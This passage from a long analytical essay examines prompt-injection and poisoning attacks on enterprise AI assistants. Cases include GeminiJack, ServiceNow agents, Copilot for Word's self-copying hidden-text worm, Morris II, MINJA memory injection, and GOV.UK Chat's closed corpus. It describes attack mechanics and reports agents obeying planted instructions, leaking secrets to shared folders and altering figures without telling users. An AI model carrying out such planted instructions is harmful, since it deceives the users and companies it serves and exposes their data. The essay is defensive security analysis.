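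An attacker can often enlarge R(u) just by sharing a document. In GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, an attacker could share a document about budgets without triggering a notification. SecurityWeek quotes the flaw's discoverers as saying that Gemini then retrieved the document when any employee searched for budgets. SC Media reported that Google had resolved the flaw by November 2025.

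The difference between reading and writing is clearest in a test of ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle internal requests. The security company AppOmni set up an employee account that could create tickets but not read other people's, and used it to put instructions in a new ticket's description. When an administrator's agent later read the ticket, it used a second agent to copy the text of a restricted ticket into the employee's own ticket. The agents could do this because they ran with the administrator's permissions.

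ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. ServiceNow replied, as Slack had at first, that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) notes that the software groups agents into one team by default, so administrators may not realise that a harmless agent can call a powerful one. AppOmni recommends splitting the teams and having a person approve each change or email.

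### Checking everyone's permissions

The rule suggested after GitLost would limit an agent to what the author of the text it handles is allowed to read. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) propose a broader rule, that an assistant should use a document only if everyone involved in the interaction is allowed to read it.

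In their example, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message. When Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply, it looks up a project's revenue, finds that it is $7 million, and proposes to meet on 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong with the date and sends the reply, which reveals the figure to Bob. A filter that scans replies for secrets would probably miss the leak too. Under the proposed rule, the assistant could not use the revenue figure without Alice's explicit consent, because Bob isn't allowed to read it.

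The rule should also have stopped the ServiceNow attack, since the agents wrote to a ticket that the employee could read. Slack AI is a harder case because it showed its answer only to the developer, so the rule would also have to count whoever wrote the retrieved messages as participants. If the assistant retrieved messages from ten colleagues, it could then use a private message only if all ten were allowed to read it, which would make the assistant much less useful. It might be more practical to search public and private channels in separate steps and never put messages from both in one context.

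The rule does nothing about Eve's false report, which everyone involved was allowed to read. Bhatt and colleagues designed it to protect confidential data and do not claim that it makes answers true.

### Newer models in a shared workspace

More recent models resist planted text better, though unevenly. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on tasks from banking, law and consulting in simulated workplaces with email, chat, calendars and 115 to 328 files. The attacker was an insider or collaborator who could create files in shared folders. In the simplest attack, the attacker also knew three or four keywords from the task, such as the client's name, and planted instructions in a file or message.

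On average, the agents read the instructions in 89% of runs and carried them out in 23%. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash never carried them out, Claude Opus 5 did in 7% of runs, and GLM 5.3 Flash did in 67%. Each model had only 30 runs, so a model that scored zero could still have a true rate of up to about 10%.

An insider can also collect stolen data without sending it outside the company. Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of leak on three models:

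| Model | Secret sent outside | Secret left where a colleague could read it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1 of 14 runs | 15 of 16 runs |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 9 of 14 | 16 of 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3 of 14 | 12 of 16 |

These rates are higher than the same models' main results, so the two sets of runs must have differed somehow, but the gap between the columns is large. The models often refused to email a secret to an outsider but agreed to save it in a shared folder or a calendar entry. In one run, DeepSeek's recorded reasoning described this as "a benign action". Microsoft's fixes after EchoLeak focused on images, links and network connections, which an attacker who can open the shared folder does not need.

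Attacks succeeded more often through new files than through existing ones. Adding a new file named after the task worked in 50% of runs on one model and 75% on another. Inserting text into a file the agent had read on an earlier attempt worked in at most 10% of runs. Locking the existing documents in a folder therefore achieves little if everyone can still add new ones.

Resistance to planted text did not protect against planted programs. When the user asked the agent to run a helper program that the attacker had replaced, the attack succeeded in more than 80% of runs on average. GPT-6 Astra, which had ignored all the planted text, ran the program every time in one version of this test. If an assistant can run code, the company has to control who can add programs to its folders, as well as who can add text.

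### Who counts as a colleague

Contractors, temporary staff and guests from partner companies often have accounts too, and a criminal who has stolen an employee's password may be able to use that employee's account. The average company has 4,468 accounts without multi-factor authentication, according to figures published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. A thief may need only a password to log in to those accounts, because they don't require a second proof of identity.

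The number of accounts that can write to the corpus therefore matters even if every employee is honest. Suppose that each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 such accounts, the chance that a thief gets at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

With five accounts, the probability is about 0.005. The 0.1% is invented, and one phishing campaign can compromise several accounts at once, but for any small risk per account, the larger group is much more likely to include a compromised account.

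Honest employees can also bring in hostile text, like the buyer who saves a supplier's email in a shared document. *DenialRAG* (2026), a paper on attacks that use a single document, lists company wikis, shared documentation and imported third-party material as ways to poison a private corpus. The threat of punishment does not prevent such imports, because the employee means no harm. The shop could ask staff to link to outside material instead of copying it, and to keep any saved copies in a folder that the assistant does not search. Some people will forget, so this only reduces the problem.

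### How many people can edit?

Most published figures measure who can see documents, and many come from security companies. Security Magazine's *40% of Google Drive files contain sensitive information* (2023) reports that Metomic, which sells data security software, scanned about 6.5 million Google Drive files and found that 34.2% were shared with people outside the company. A further 350,000 files were open to anyone with the link, according to TechRadar's *Huge amounts of Google Drive files containing sensitive data*. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that one in ten cloud records is open to all employees.

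A shared file may be read-only, so these numbers do not show how many people can change it. They also come from companies with an interest in finding the problem. Still, they suggest that many organisations share documents loosely, and edit rights may be equally loose. Some organisations could not easily check who has those rights. *Nearly two-thirds of companies have lost track of their data* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a survey by Thales, another security vendor, which found that only 34% of organisations know where all their data is.

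Microsoft's advice also focuses on who can read files. *What's New in Security & Compliance for SharePoint* lists common causes of "oversharing", including a default setting that shares files with everyone and a built-in group called "everyone except external users". It warns that files shared with this group appear directly in Copilot's searches. The warning is about secrets reaching too many people, but Eve could also share a false report with the group and have it turn up in the whole company's answers. A company that reviews its permissions before introducing an assistant should therefore also list who can edit each folder, add files to it, or share a file with everyone.

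### Are colleagues a smaller risk?

For deliberate attacks, it is mostly true that colleagues are much safer than strangers. There are fewer of them, the company knows who they are, and they risk their jobs with each attempt, while a stranger can keep trying with almost nothing to lose. Eve could also have lied to Bob without Copilot, but most employees don't lie to their colleagues.

Insiders know more about what their colleagues will ask, but this may be a modest advantage. In tests on four models, Yang et al. found that knowing the task's keywords raised the attack success rate by 5 to 15 percentage points on three models and lowered it by 5 points on the fourth.

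Accountability is the weaker part of the objection, because it depends on tracing a bad answer to the person who wrote the source. In ConfusedPilot and in Slack AI, the answer could fail to cite that source. To fix this, the retrieval program can log the text, author and version of each passage it fetches, whether or not the model cites it, and keep the log when someone deletes the document. Bob's company could then find Eve. If a thief had used her account, the log would point to the wrong person, but it would still show which account to lock and which documents to remove.

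The argument from small numbers also weakens as an organisation grows. It holds for a shop with 40 staff, but a multinational may have tens of thousands of accounts, many belonging to contractors whom nobody in the head office has met. Such a company can reduce the number of people able to add text by indexing only folders that a few people can change. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, similarly relies on a corpus that only authorised editors can change. But the company's assistant would then lose the chat messages and working notes where colleagues record much of what they know.

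## Copilot in Word: instructions copied into new internal documents

A company that checks who can edit its folders may overlook text generated by Copilot, which drafts reports and summaries that employees save under their own names. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed that Copilot could copy an attacker's instructions from an outside file into a new internal document, and then from that document into another.

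### How the copying worked

Måløy (2026), in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website while writing a financial report. An attacker has compromised the site and hidden instructions in the file. When the employee gives the file to Copilot for Word as source material, Copilot changes figures in the report and copies the hidden instructions into it. When a colleague later uses this report to draft another, Copilot does the same to the new report, without using the original file.

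The instructions were in white, eight-point text on a white page, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*. Copilot removes colour and font size before it passes a document to the model, so the model received the hidden words as ordinary text. One instruction was to halve every financial figure in a quarterly report. The other, presented as a rule for tracking sources, was to copy the whole hidden text into the new document and conceal it there. Copilot followed both and mentioned neither to the user, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* (2026).

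Smith stresses in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* that the attack ran only when Copilot processed an infected file during a task, not when someone opened or shared it. A user could attach the file, or Copilot could find it on its own in the user's OneDrive through Work IQ, which searches for relevant material. According to Microsoft, Work IQ also draws on files that colleagues share in SharePoint. The first victim might have avoided the attack by not using a stranger's file, but the next might never choose a file and would have little reason to distrust a colleague's report.

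Smith found no public evidence that anyone had used the method against a real organisation.

### What Microsoft changed in 144 days

Måløy reported the attack on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. On 3 April Microsoft released a new version of Copilot's editing feature. On 9 April Måløy found that this version blocked his original wording, but he succeeded the same day with new wording and a new task, altering financial figures. Microsoft opened a second case and later asked him to delay publication until 15 July. On 14 July it moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy reproduced the attack, including the instructions' self-copying, on the even newer GPT-5.6. He gave Microsoft two more weeks and published on 28 July, when the attack still worked. He withheld the exact wording.

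TechRadar quotes Microsoft as saying it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher". That fits Måløy's account if "findings" means the specific prompts he submitted, because the fixes made some wordings fail while others still worked.

Måløy doubts that a filter can solve this, because a model has to read a text to judge whether it is hostile, and by then the text is already influencing the judgement. iTnews reports in *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* that a separate detector would need to be about as capable as the model it protects.

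This argument is strong against filters that judge meaning but weaker against a check for hidden text, because software can detect white text on a white page without interpreting it. If Copilot dropped all text that a reader could not see, the attacker would have to put the instructions in plain view, perhaps in a long appendix, where somebody might notice them. Word's Document Inspector doesn't catch white text on a white background, so Smith advises selecting everything in a copy of the file and setting the font colour to automatic, which few people will do for every attachment.

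### Morris II

Måløy traces the idea to an experiment by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), described in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. They built an email assistant that stored incoming messages in its corpus and retrieved them when drafting new ones, and showed that one message could spread from assistant to assistant. They called the attack Morris II after the Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet in 1988. Greshake and colleagues had already tested a mock email assistant in 2023 that spread a hostile message in a simpler way.

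Cohen and colleagues describe the attacker's text as three pieces. A jailbreak j gets the model to obey what follows, r tells it to repeat the text in its output, and m sets a harmful task. Leaving out the ordinary text around these pieces, a model G turns the input into

G(j ∥ r ∥ m) → j ∥ r ∥ m ∥ p

where p is the result of the harmful task, such as a list of private details from the user's other emails. Because the output contains the whole input, it can do the same to the next assistant that retrieves it. Måløy's hidden text also combined an instruction to copy with a harmful task. But the example that Cohen and colleagues printed used an obvious role-playing game as its jailbreak, while Måløy made the copying sound like routine bookkeeping.

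An application is vulnerable to such a worm if it accepts input from users, routinely adds new data to its corpus, exchanges messages with other copies of itself, and uses retrieval to write those messages. The attacker only needs to be able to send an email, and doesn't have to know which language model or embedding model the target uses.

The test used emails from the Enron archive, 2,000 messages from 20 employees according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). About one in five emails that an infected assistant generated compromised a new assistant. Cohen and colleagues ran the test in a laboratory on an application they had written, so the experiment shows that such a worm can work, but not how well it would get past a commercial product's filters.

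A worm tends to spread if each carrier produces more than one new carrier on average, and to die out if each produces fewer than one. This average is R = n × c, where n is the number of chances of copying each carrier leads to and c is the probability that each chance succeeds. If c is 0.2, the one-in-five figure, the worm tends to spread when each infected assistant writes more than five emails to assistants that are still clean. An office worker could easily send that many in a morning.

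As a made-up example, suppose that employees draft three new documents from each infected Word document, and that Copilot copies the instructions 40% of the time. Each infected document then produces an average of 1.2 more (R = 1.2), and after ten rounds the attacker's one file has led to about 30 others. If a fix halves the copying rate, R falls to 0.6, and the expected total is 2.5 documents, including the first. A fix that a researcher can still get past may therefore prevent an outbreak, but only until an attacker finds wording that brings the copying rate back up. Måløy twice found such wording in no more than a day or so.

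Cohen and colleagues also built a detector, the Virtual Donkey, which looks for suspicious similarity between a model's input and its output. It caught every worm in the test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. At that rate, an office whose assistants write 1,000 emails a day would see about 15 false alarms a day. The detector would probably raise more false alarms in Word, where people often want a new report to repeat passages from an old one.

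Researchers have since tested worms in other settings. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrates a self-copying attack across a production-scale system of AI agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) tests instructions that spread through stored files, in up to three steps between different agent programs, and are designed to survive summarising and paraphrasing.

### An employee's name on an outsider's words

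A rule that admits only documents by employees would keep the compromised market analysis out of the corpus, but it would admit the financial report, since an employee made and saved it. Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) notes that the attack is hard to trace because legitimate users create and edit the infected files.

The restriction can fail even if Copilot never searches outside text, because an employee can still attach an outside file to a single task. Attaching the file is safer than saving it, but only if nobody saves what Copilot writes from it.

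Errors can also spread into internal documents without hidden instructions. Suppose a trade magazine article wrongly claims that customers can steam-clean any mattress. The furniture shop's buyer asks Copilot to summarize the article and saves the summary to the shared drive. A colleague updating the shop's internal page on mattress care finds the summary and adds a line about steam-cleaning.

| Document | Recorded author | Origin of the steam-cleaning claim | Admitted under an "employees only" rule? |
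|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine article | The magazine | The magazine | No |
| Copilot's summary | The buyer | The magazine | Yes |
| Internal care page | The colleague | The magazine | Yes |

Although nobody in this example broke a rule, the shop's assistant can now tell customers to steam-clean their mattresses and cite an internal page with a named author. A false claim gets into internal documents this way more easily than an instruction does, because a good summary should keep an article's main claims. The colleague would probably leave out an instruction when writing the new line by hand, but Copilot might keep it.

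The earlier count of the people who can influence an answer was therefore too low. W(d) was the set of people who can write to document d. Let S(d) be the set of documents that the assistant had in its context when it wrote d. The people who can influence d are then

W\*(d) = W(d) ∪ ⋃ W\*(s), taken over every document s in S(d).

The definition is recursive because the sources may have sources of their own. For the buyer's summary, W(d) may contain only the buyer, but W\*(d) also includes everyone who could change the magazine's article. Software can record S(d) when an assistant writes a document, but usually not when a person reads one document and types another.

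### Systems that store their own output

In Word, a generated document enters the corpus because somebody saves it. Some other systems add the model's output to the corpus deliberately. *WRITEBACK-RAG* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of questions with known answers to find the documents that help a model answer correctly. A language model then condenses those documents into a short passage, typically 70 to 90 tokens, which the system indexes for future questions. Scores rose in all 48 combinations of retrieval method, model and test, by 2.14 percentage points on average.

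Lu and colleagues warn that invented details "may be written back and later retrieved". They did not test attacks, but the system's design suggests how one might work. The system keeps a document if it helps produce the right answer to a training question. This check would tend to reject a planted document that gets the answer wrong, but not one that gets the answer right and adds a falsehood about something else. When no single document passes, the system uses the top two search results anyway. This happened for 96% of the passages built from one of the six question sets, so the check should not be treated as a security measure.

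Condensing also mixes sources. On HotpotQA, the average condensed passage drew on nearly five documents. If one of those documents is malicious, deleting it doesn't remove the passage, and the passage's wording doesn't show which sentences came from which document.

Retrieval models may also rank the copies above the originals. Simform, a software company, cites research from KDD, a data mining conference, that found these models rank machine-written text above human text with the same meaning. If this holds in company corpora, the buyer's summary could outrank a mattress manufacturer's care instructions.

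### Memory that users write by asking questions

An assistant with a memory stores notes or records of past conversations and retrieves them later. These records are also part of the corpus, and a person may be able to write to them even without permission to edit any document. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) call their version of an attack through these records MINJA in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*.

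The agents in the study save each question together with the reasoning used to answer it. For each new question, the agent retrieves the three to five most similar records as worked examples. All users share one memory. In the medical version of the attack, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker first asks an ordinary question about A and adds a note claiming that A's data has moved to B's record. The agent follows the note in its reasoning and saves the exchange. The attacker then asks similar questions with less and less of the note, and the agent keeps redirecting to B because it imitates its earlier records. The memory ends up containing normal-looking questions about A with the false redirection in the saved reasoning, so a doctor who asks about A may receive B's prescriptions.

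On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the record the attacker wanted, and 76.8% of victims' later questions went wrong. The share of victims' questions that went wrong ranged from 57% for patient records to 99% for a shopping agent.

These memories were very small, which favoured the attacker. Most tests mixed 15 hostile questions with 50 ordinary ones, while a busy assistant might store thousands. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the success rate on patient records fell from 69% to 31%. The rate stayed above 80% in the two other settings they tried, probably because the agent doesn't retrieve ordinary records about other subjects in place of hostile ones about the right subject. The agents ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so newer models may behave differently.

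Filtering worked poorly. A detector given a description of the medical attack caught 131 of 135 hostile questions on patient records, but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. A detector given general instructions caught 53 of the shopping attacks, and it wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions on patient records.

Giving each user a separate memory looks much better. An attacker could still take over the victim's account, as Dong and colleagues object, but that is far harder than asking a question, and it would let the attacker read the victim's data anyway. For a customer service assistant, separate memories would stop the attack as demonstrated, but the assistant couldn't learn from one customer how to help another.

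Separate memories don't protect users who bring in the hostile text themselves. Earlier in 2026, Måløy had shown that a web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The memory persisted across sessions until the user deleted it. Microsoft fixed that flaw. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were already embedding prompts meant to make assistants remember and recommend those companies, and that the results varied between assistants.

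### Labelling generated text

Måløy suggests that generated documents should include a record of their sources and of what the model changed. This wouldn't prevent an attack, but it would let a company trace one afterward. A "written with AI" label alone is much less useful because it leaves out what Copilot had read. In an office where Copilot helps with most documents, most would have the label, including the harmless ones.

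With that record, a company could give each new document the trust level of its least trusted source. The buyer's summary would then count as outside text, and the shop's assistant would not retrieve it. Microsoft already does something similar for confidentiality. According to Microsoft, Word documents that Copilot drafts can carry existing sensitivity labels, and Collab365 Spaces (2026) reports that users previously had to remember this step themselves. However, those labels record who may read a text, and a public web page with hostile instructions isn't confidential.

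The rule has to count everything in the context, including documents that Copilot fetched and seemingly ignored, because nobody can reliably tell which of them influenced the output. Labels therefore spread quickly. Suppose that 10% of the documents Copilot can read come from outside, and that it reads five, chosen independently, for each one it writes. The share of new documents with at least one outside source is

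1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

If Copilot then writes a second round of documents using only the first round as sources, the share that counts as outside text is 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93. Before long almost everything counts as outside text, and employees will want to switch the rule off. The company can slow this by having Copilot draft important documents from approved sources only, or by letting an editor restore a document's trusted status after checking its facts and looking for hidden text, which takes time. CaMeL and FIDES set out formal rules for combining trust labels.

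### Separate indexes and rollback

Keeping generated text in a separate index avoids some of this bookkeeping. Lu and colleagues store their condensed passages apart from the original corpus, search both, and merge the results. The company can then inspect the generated passages or delete them all without touching the originals. But a bad passage can still end up in an answer if the assistant searches both indexes. To prevent that, the assistant has to leave out the generated index, at least for questions where a mistake would do serious harm. The shop might let staff search Copilot's meeting summaries but answer customers only from pages that people wrote and checked.

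Rollback is easiest when the company can regenerate its generated text. Lu and colleagues built the passages for one large question set in half an hour on two high-end processors. A company that discovers a hostile document could delete it, discard every generated passage and rebuild them all from the remaining documents, without working out which passages were affected.

Employees' reports are harder to undo, because people have edited them and made decisions based on them. Restoring the whole drive to an earlier date would remove the infected files, but also everyone's other work since then. If the company had a record of the sources used in each document, it could instead list every document derived from the hostile one and deal with each. Smith advises restoring a clean earlier version instead of deleting only the suspicious line, and comparing figures, names and deadlines with trusted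 records. Removing the white text from a report with halved figures doesn't correct the figures, and the accounts database is the obvious place to find the right ones.

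## GOV.UK Chat: a corpus that only authorised editors can change

GOV.UK Chat answers the public's questions about tax, benefits, driving and other dealings with the British government. It retrieves only from guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. It doesn't search email, shared drives or web forms, and its own answers don't enter the index unless an editor publishes them. Its corpus is closer to closed than that of any assistant described so far.

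The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, built the first prototype in July 2023. It tested a web version with about 10,000 people in a pilot that began in November 2024, and a version in the GOV.UK phone app with 641 people in October 2025. GDS reports in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that it quietly added Chat to the app for everyone on 26 March 2026. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. In August, GDS still called the tool experimental in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) and planned to start testing ways to offer it on the website later in the year.

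### What the index contains

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but Chat's index covers only about 100,000 of them, according to a description that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025. Software removes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data, along with material that GDS considers unsuitable for a chatbot. It then splits the remaining pages at their headings into about 700,000 passages. DSIT says the filtering is for privacy and quality and doesn't mention searching for hostile instructions, but leaving out about six in seven pages still gives an attacker fewer places to plant text.

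Chat's index updates automatically when the website changes. *Message Queue consumption*, a GDS guide for its developers, explains that the publishing system sends out a message containing the page's text whenever somebody publishes or changes a page. Chat's software first checks that it has not already indexed a newer version. It then checks that the page is in English, belongs to a supported type and has not been withdrawn. If the page fails any of these three checks, the software deletes its passages from the index. Otherwise it compares the new passages with the old ones and creates embeddings for any that have changed.

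Nobody uploads documents to Chat separately, so normally only people who can publish on GOV.UK can write to its corpus.

### Who can publish

Departments publish through programs such as Whitehall Publisher. A new account can write drafts but not publish them. An account with "editor" permission can publish and review other people's drafts. In *Publishing accounts and permissions*, GDS limits most organisations to five "managing editors", who have further powers, but gives no limit for ordinary editors. GDS's own content team manages the pages for the general public and small businesses. In *Editorial reviews and mainstream content* (2013), GDS said that a second person checked each of those pages before publication, though it now warns that the post may be out of date.

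An editor in a department can skip the second check. *Publish standard content types*, GDS's guidance for departments, describes a "force publish" option for rare cases, such as when a page is urgent and no other editor is available. The editor gives a reason and publishes the page, and Whitehall Publisher flags it as "not reviewed" until another editor approves it. GDS does not list that approval among its conditions for indexing a page, so Chat can probably use the page before a second person has read it.

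GDS could close this gap by showing such a page on the website immediately but keeping it out of Chat until somebody approves it. Chat would then lack the most urgent guidance, perhaps on a new flood payment, just when people were asking about it.

### Attackers who remain

The restriction removes the attackers who needed only an email address, a web form or a page on the open web. Others remain:

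| Attacker | Does the closed corpus stop them? | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger who sends an email or edits a public web page | Yes | None needed for this route |
| Outsider whose text a department copies or attaches | Only if an editor notices | Indexing software may not read attached PDFs |
| Thief who takes over an editor's account | No | Two-step verification; review, unless the thief skips it |
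| Person who can alter the indexing software or the index | No | Controls on access to those systems |
| User who types hostile instructions | No | Checks on the question and the answer |

A dishonest editor could do what the thief does, as in any workplace, but would risk a job and probably a prosecution.

GDS makes stealing an account harder than it is in many companies. According to *Manage your own account*, most accounts require two-step verification, and GDS suspends accounts after 45 days without use. But a corpus with many authorised editors is still only loosely closed, because an attacker needs to steal just one of their accounts. If 1,000 people could publish, and each account had the 0.1% yearly risk of theft invented earlier for company accounts, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 63%. If two-step verification cut the risk per account to a tenth of that,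 the chance would still be about 10%.

Honest editors can also let outside text in. A department might publish a contractor's report or copy a trade association's advice into its own page. Under GDS's guide *Choose a content type*, departments can publish guidance either directly on the site or as an attached document. The indexing software works on a page's HTML (its underlying code), and GDS's description of the software does not mention PDFs. If it ignores them, hidden text in a PDF would not reach Chat, but neither would any useful guidance in it. Text that an editor pastes into the page itself does reach Chat, and so would instructions that an AI writing assistant had copied into an editor's draft, as Copilot did in Word. In both cases, the protection depends on a reviewer noticing the problem.

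### If a planted page got in

An attacker could probably get a planted page retrieved without much trouble. The attacker that Chang and colleagues studied could not read the rest of the corpus and had to know or guess the embedding model. But GOV.UK's pages are public, and DSIT names the embedding model, a version of Amazon's Titan that anyone can rent. An attacker could build a rough copy of the index, try likely questions on it and measure how high a planted page would have to score. GDS also adjusts the ranking by document type to favour current and relevant pages (*Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). This could make a planted page harder to retrieve if GDS ranks its type low, but someone who stole an editor's account could change a page that already ranks well.

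We don't know whether Claude, the Anthropic model that Chat uses, would follow a planted instruction. Chat passes each passage to Claude in a structured format that also includes the page's description and headings. Like role tags, these labels may make Claude less likely to follow a planted instruction, but they can't reliably prevent it.

GDS describes two safety checks in *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. Before Chat answers, a model checks the user's question for attempts to manipulate the system. Afterwards, a model checks the answer for problems such as personal data, advice on illegal acts or political rhetoric. GDS decided to add the second check in 2024, after testers found problems that it did not believe better prompts could solve (*Output guardrails*, 2024). Neither check covers the retrieved passages. The second might catch a political rant caused by a planted page, but it would be less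 likely to catch a fraudster's telephone number or a false deadline for a tax return, because these look like parts of a normal answer.

The possible damage is limited because Chat only answers questions and, DSIT states, does not make decisions or take actions for users. It cannot send a message or change a tax record, so the main danger is a false answer that carries the government's authority. Each answer links to its source pages, which helps users notice when the model has misread one. But if the page itself is false, the link will seem to confirm the answer.

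Chat could also leak personal information, because it keeps a history of each user's conversations and people may describe an illness or a debt when asking about benefits. The software rejects questions that contain common forms of telephone number, email address or card number, but this pattern search won't recognise a description of somebody's health. In the Slack AI attack, planted text made the assistant put a secret into a link. GDS has designed Chat's output to avoid invented links, which might block the same attack, but it has not published a test of this.

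Anyone who can publish a false page on GOV.UK can deceive the public without Chat. Chat would make things worse by repeating the falsehood to people who would never have opened the page, and by following instructions that human readers could not see. However, many people, including the department's own staff, might see a visible falsehood on GOV.UK and report it, whereas a false page in a company's internal handbook might have very few readers.

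### Between the website and the index

An attacker who could write to the message queue, or directly to the index, would not need an editor's account. The planted passage would never appear on GOV.UK, so no reviewer or reader of the website could spot it. A user who followed the link in the chat's answer would find that the page did not match the answer, but most people probably don't check that closely.

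This kind of tampering should be fairly easy to detect, because the website holds a correct copy of every passage. A separate program could fetch the published pages each night, split them by the same rules and compare them with the index. Any indexed passage without a match would be either an error or planted text. A company that indexes its mail and chat has no approved original to compare against. GDS's public documentation does not describe such a check, and the check would not catch an attacker who changed the published page itself.

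Developers can remove a bad page from Chat by adding its identifier to a private list and running a command that deletes all its passages, according to *Excluding content from the index*. This would work even if taking the page off the website had failed to remove it from the index.

GDS publishes Chat's code, which lets outsiders look for mistakes in it, but keeps the prompts private. It explains in *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) that its tests had shown the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage.

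### What the trials and security tests found

GDS has mainly tested Chat against attacks by its users. Over the two pilots, it counted 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the system, or trick it into an inappropriate or harmful reply. GDS reports in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that its safeguards stopped them all. Users asked roughly 26,500 questions in total, so about one in 52 was a jailbreak attempt.

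That is a good result, though it leaves room for a low success rate. If each attempt had a 0.6% chance of success, independently of the rest, all 508 would still fail about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁸ ≈ 0.05.

The count also includes only the attempts that GDS identified, and GDS does not explain how it did so. An attempt subtle enough to fool the safeguards might also have gone uncounted. People who joined a government pilot may have been less determined than criminals would be.

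DSIT reports that the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, also tried to jailbreak Chat, as did testers in an IT security assessment completed in September 2025. Both found the system resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail. DSIT does not report how many attempts were made or how many succeeded. In an answer to Parliament in March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd said that Anthropic had also helped with the safeguards and testing. Anthropic supplies the model, so it knows the model well but is not an independent judge of it.

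GDS acknowledged in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that it could not fully prevent jailbreaking, but reassured the public that only people who set out to make the system misbehave would see the results. This is mostly true of direct injection, where usually only the attacker sees the output. It would not be true of a planted page, which could affect any user whose question retrieved it.

It also overlooks people who paste in someone else's text. Someone who receives a letter demanding unpaid tax might copy it into Chat and ask whether it is genuine. A fraudster who anticipated this could include an instruction telling Chat to confirm the demand. The closed corpus does not prevent this attack, because the instruction arrives with the user's question. The check on questions might stop it, but would have to distinguish a hostile instruction from an honest request to examine one.

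None of the tests that GDS and DSIT describe used planted content, so the benefit of Chat's closed corpus is inferred from who can publish and has not been measured. The inference is strong for strangers, who have no ordinary way to put text on the site. It is much weaker for an attacker who has already got a page in, but that case would be simple to test. GDS could add pages with harmless planted instructions to a private copy of the index, ask the most common user questions, and count how often Chat retrieved the pages and followed the instructions. GDS could then repeat the test with pages that contain false statements but no instructions.

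### Official advice on vetted sources

The Western Australian government's *Reference Architecture* for public services that use AI calls for a threat model (a list of the ways an attack could happen) that covers both prompt injection and "retrieval poisoning". It also calls for an evaluation plan with a representative corpus.

British ministers have recognised the danger of outside material since at least 2024. Willison quotes a parliamentary answer in which Lord Vallance wrote that the government's generative AI framework had assessed prompt injection, including from "material provided outside of government". That risk applies directly to an assistant that reads letters from the public, but Chat largely avoids it as long as departments write their own guidance.

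Chat has no tools that act on a user's behalf, which also fits David C's advice, in the National Cyber Security Centre article, not to rely only on keeping hostile text out. That may change, as GDS is experimenting with AI that completes tasks for users and wants Chat to be able to pass people to a department's support staff. If a future version could fill in a benefit claim, one planted page might cause false claims as well as false answers. If it could read case files, the corpus would no longer be closed, because those files would contain letters and statements from the public.

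### What the restriction costs

Chat answers 88% of the questions that fall within its scope, and GDS's assessors rate 90% of its answers as accurate, up from 76% in the earliest tests. If both rates apply to the same questions, out of 100 questions within scope, Chat answers about 79 accurately and 9 inaccurately, and leaves 12 unanswered. GDS says the inaccurate answers are often incomplete. These errors occur without an attacker, so a closed corpus does not by itself make answers reliable.

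Only some of those failures come from the restriction. Some users phrased their questions unclearly, and GDS helped by having Chat ask what they meant. In other cases GOV.UK has little guidance on the subject, so Chat gives a partial answer or none. An assistant that searched the whole web might find the missing information on a charity's website or a fraudster's page. The index also leaves out pages in languages other than English, so Chat cannot use guidance that departments publish in Welsh.

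Some users wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their personal details. Chat can explain the rules for a tax refund but not why a particular refund is late, and adding more guidance to the corpus would not fix this.

A closed corpus can also go out of date. Chat reduces this risk because a change on the website triggers an update to its index. But if the indexing software encounters an unexpected error, it discards the update without retrying, on the assumption that someone must fix the code first. Until someone does, Chat may quote the old version of a page while the website shows the new one. Monitoring software reports these errors to developers, so the problem should not go unnoticed for long. A page that its department has forgotten to revise is harder to catch, because Chat's answer matches the outdated website.

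Editorial work is usually the largest cost, but GDS didn't need a new team of editors for Chat because departments already wrote and maintained GOV.UK's guidance for people to read. A company whose knowledge is scattered across emails and chat messages has to write its corpus first and then keep it up to date.

Suppose that the furniture shop wants 200 approved pages and checks each one twice a year. If the writer spends 30 minutes on each check and a second person spends 15, the work takes

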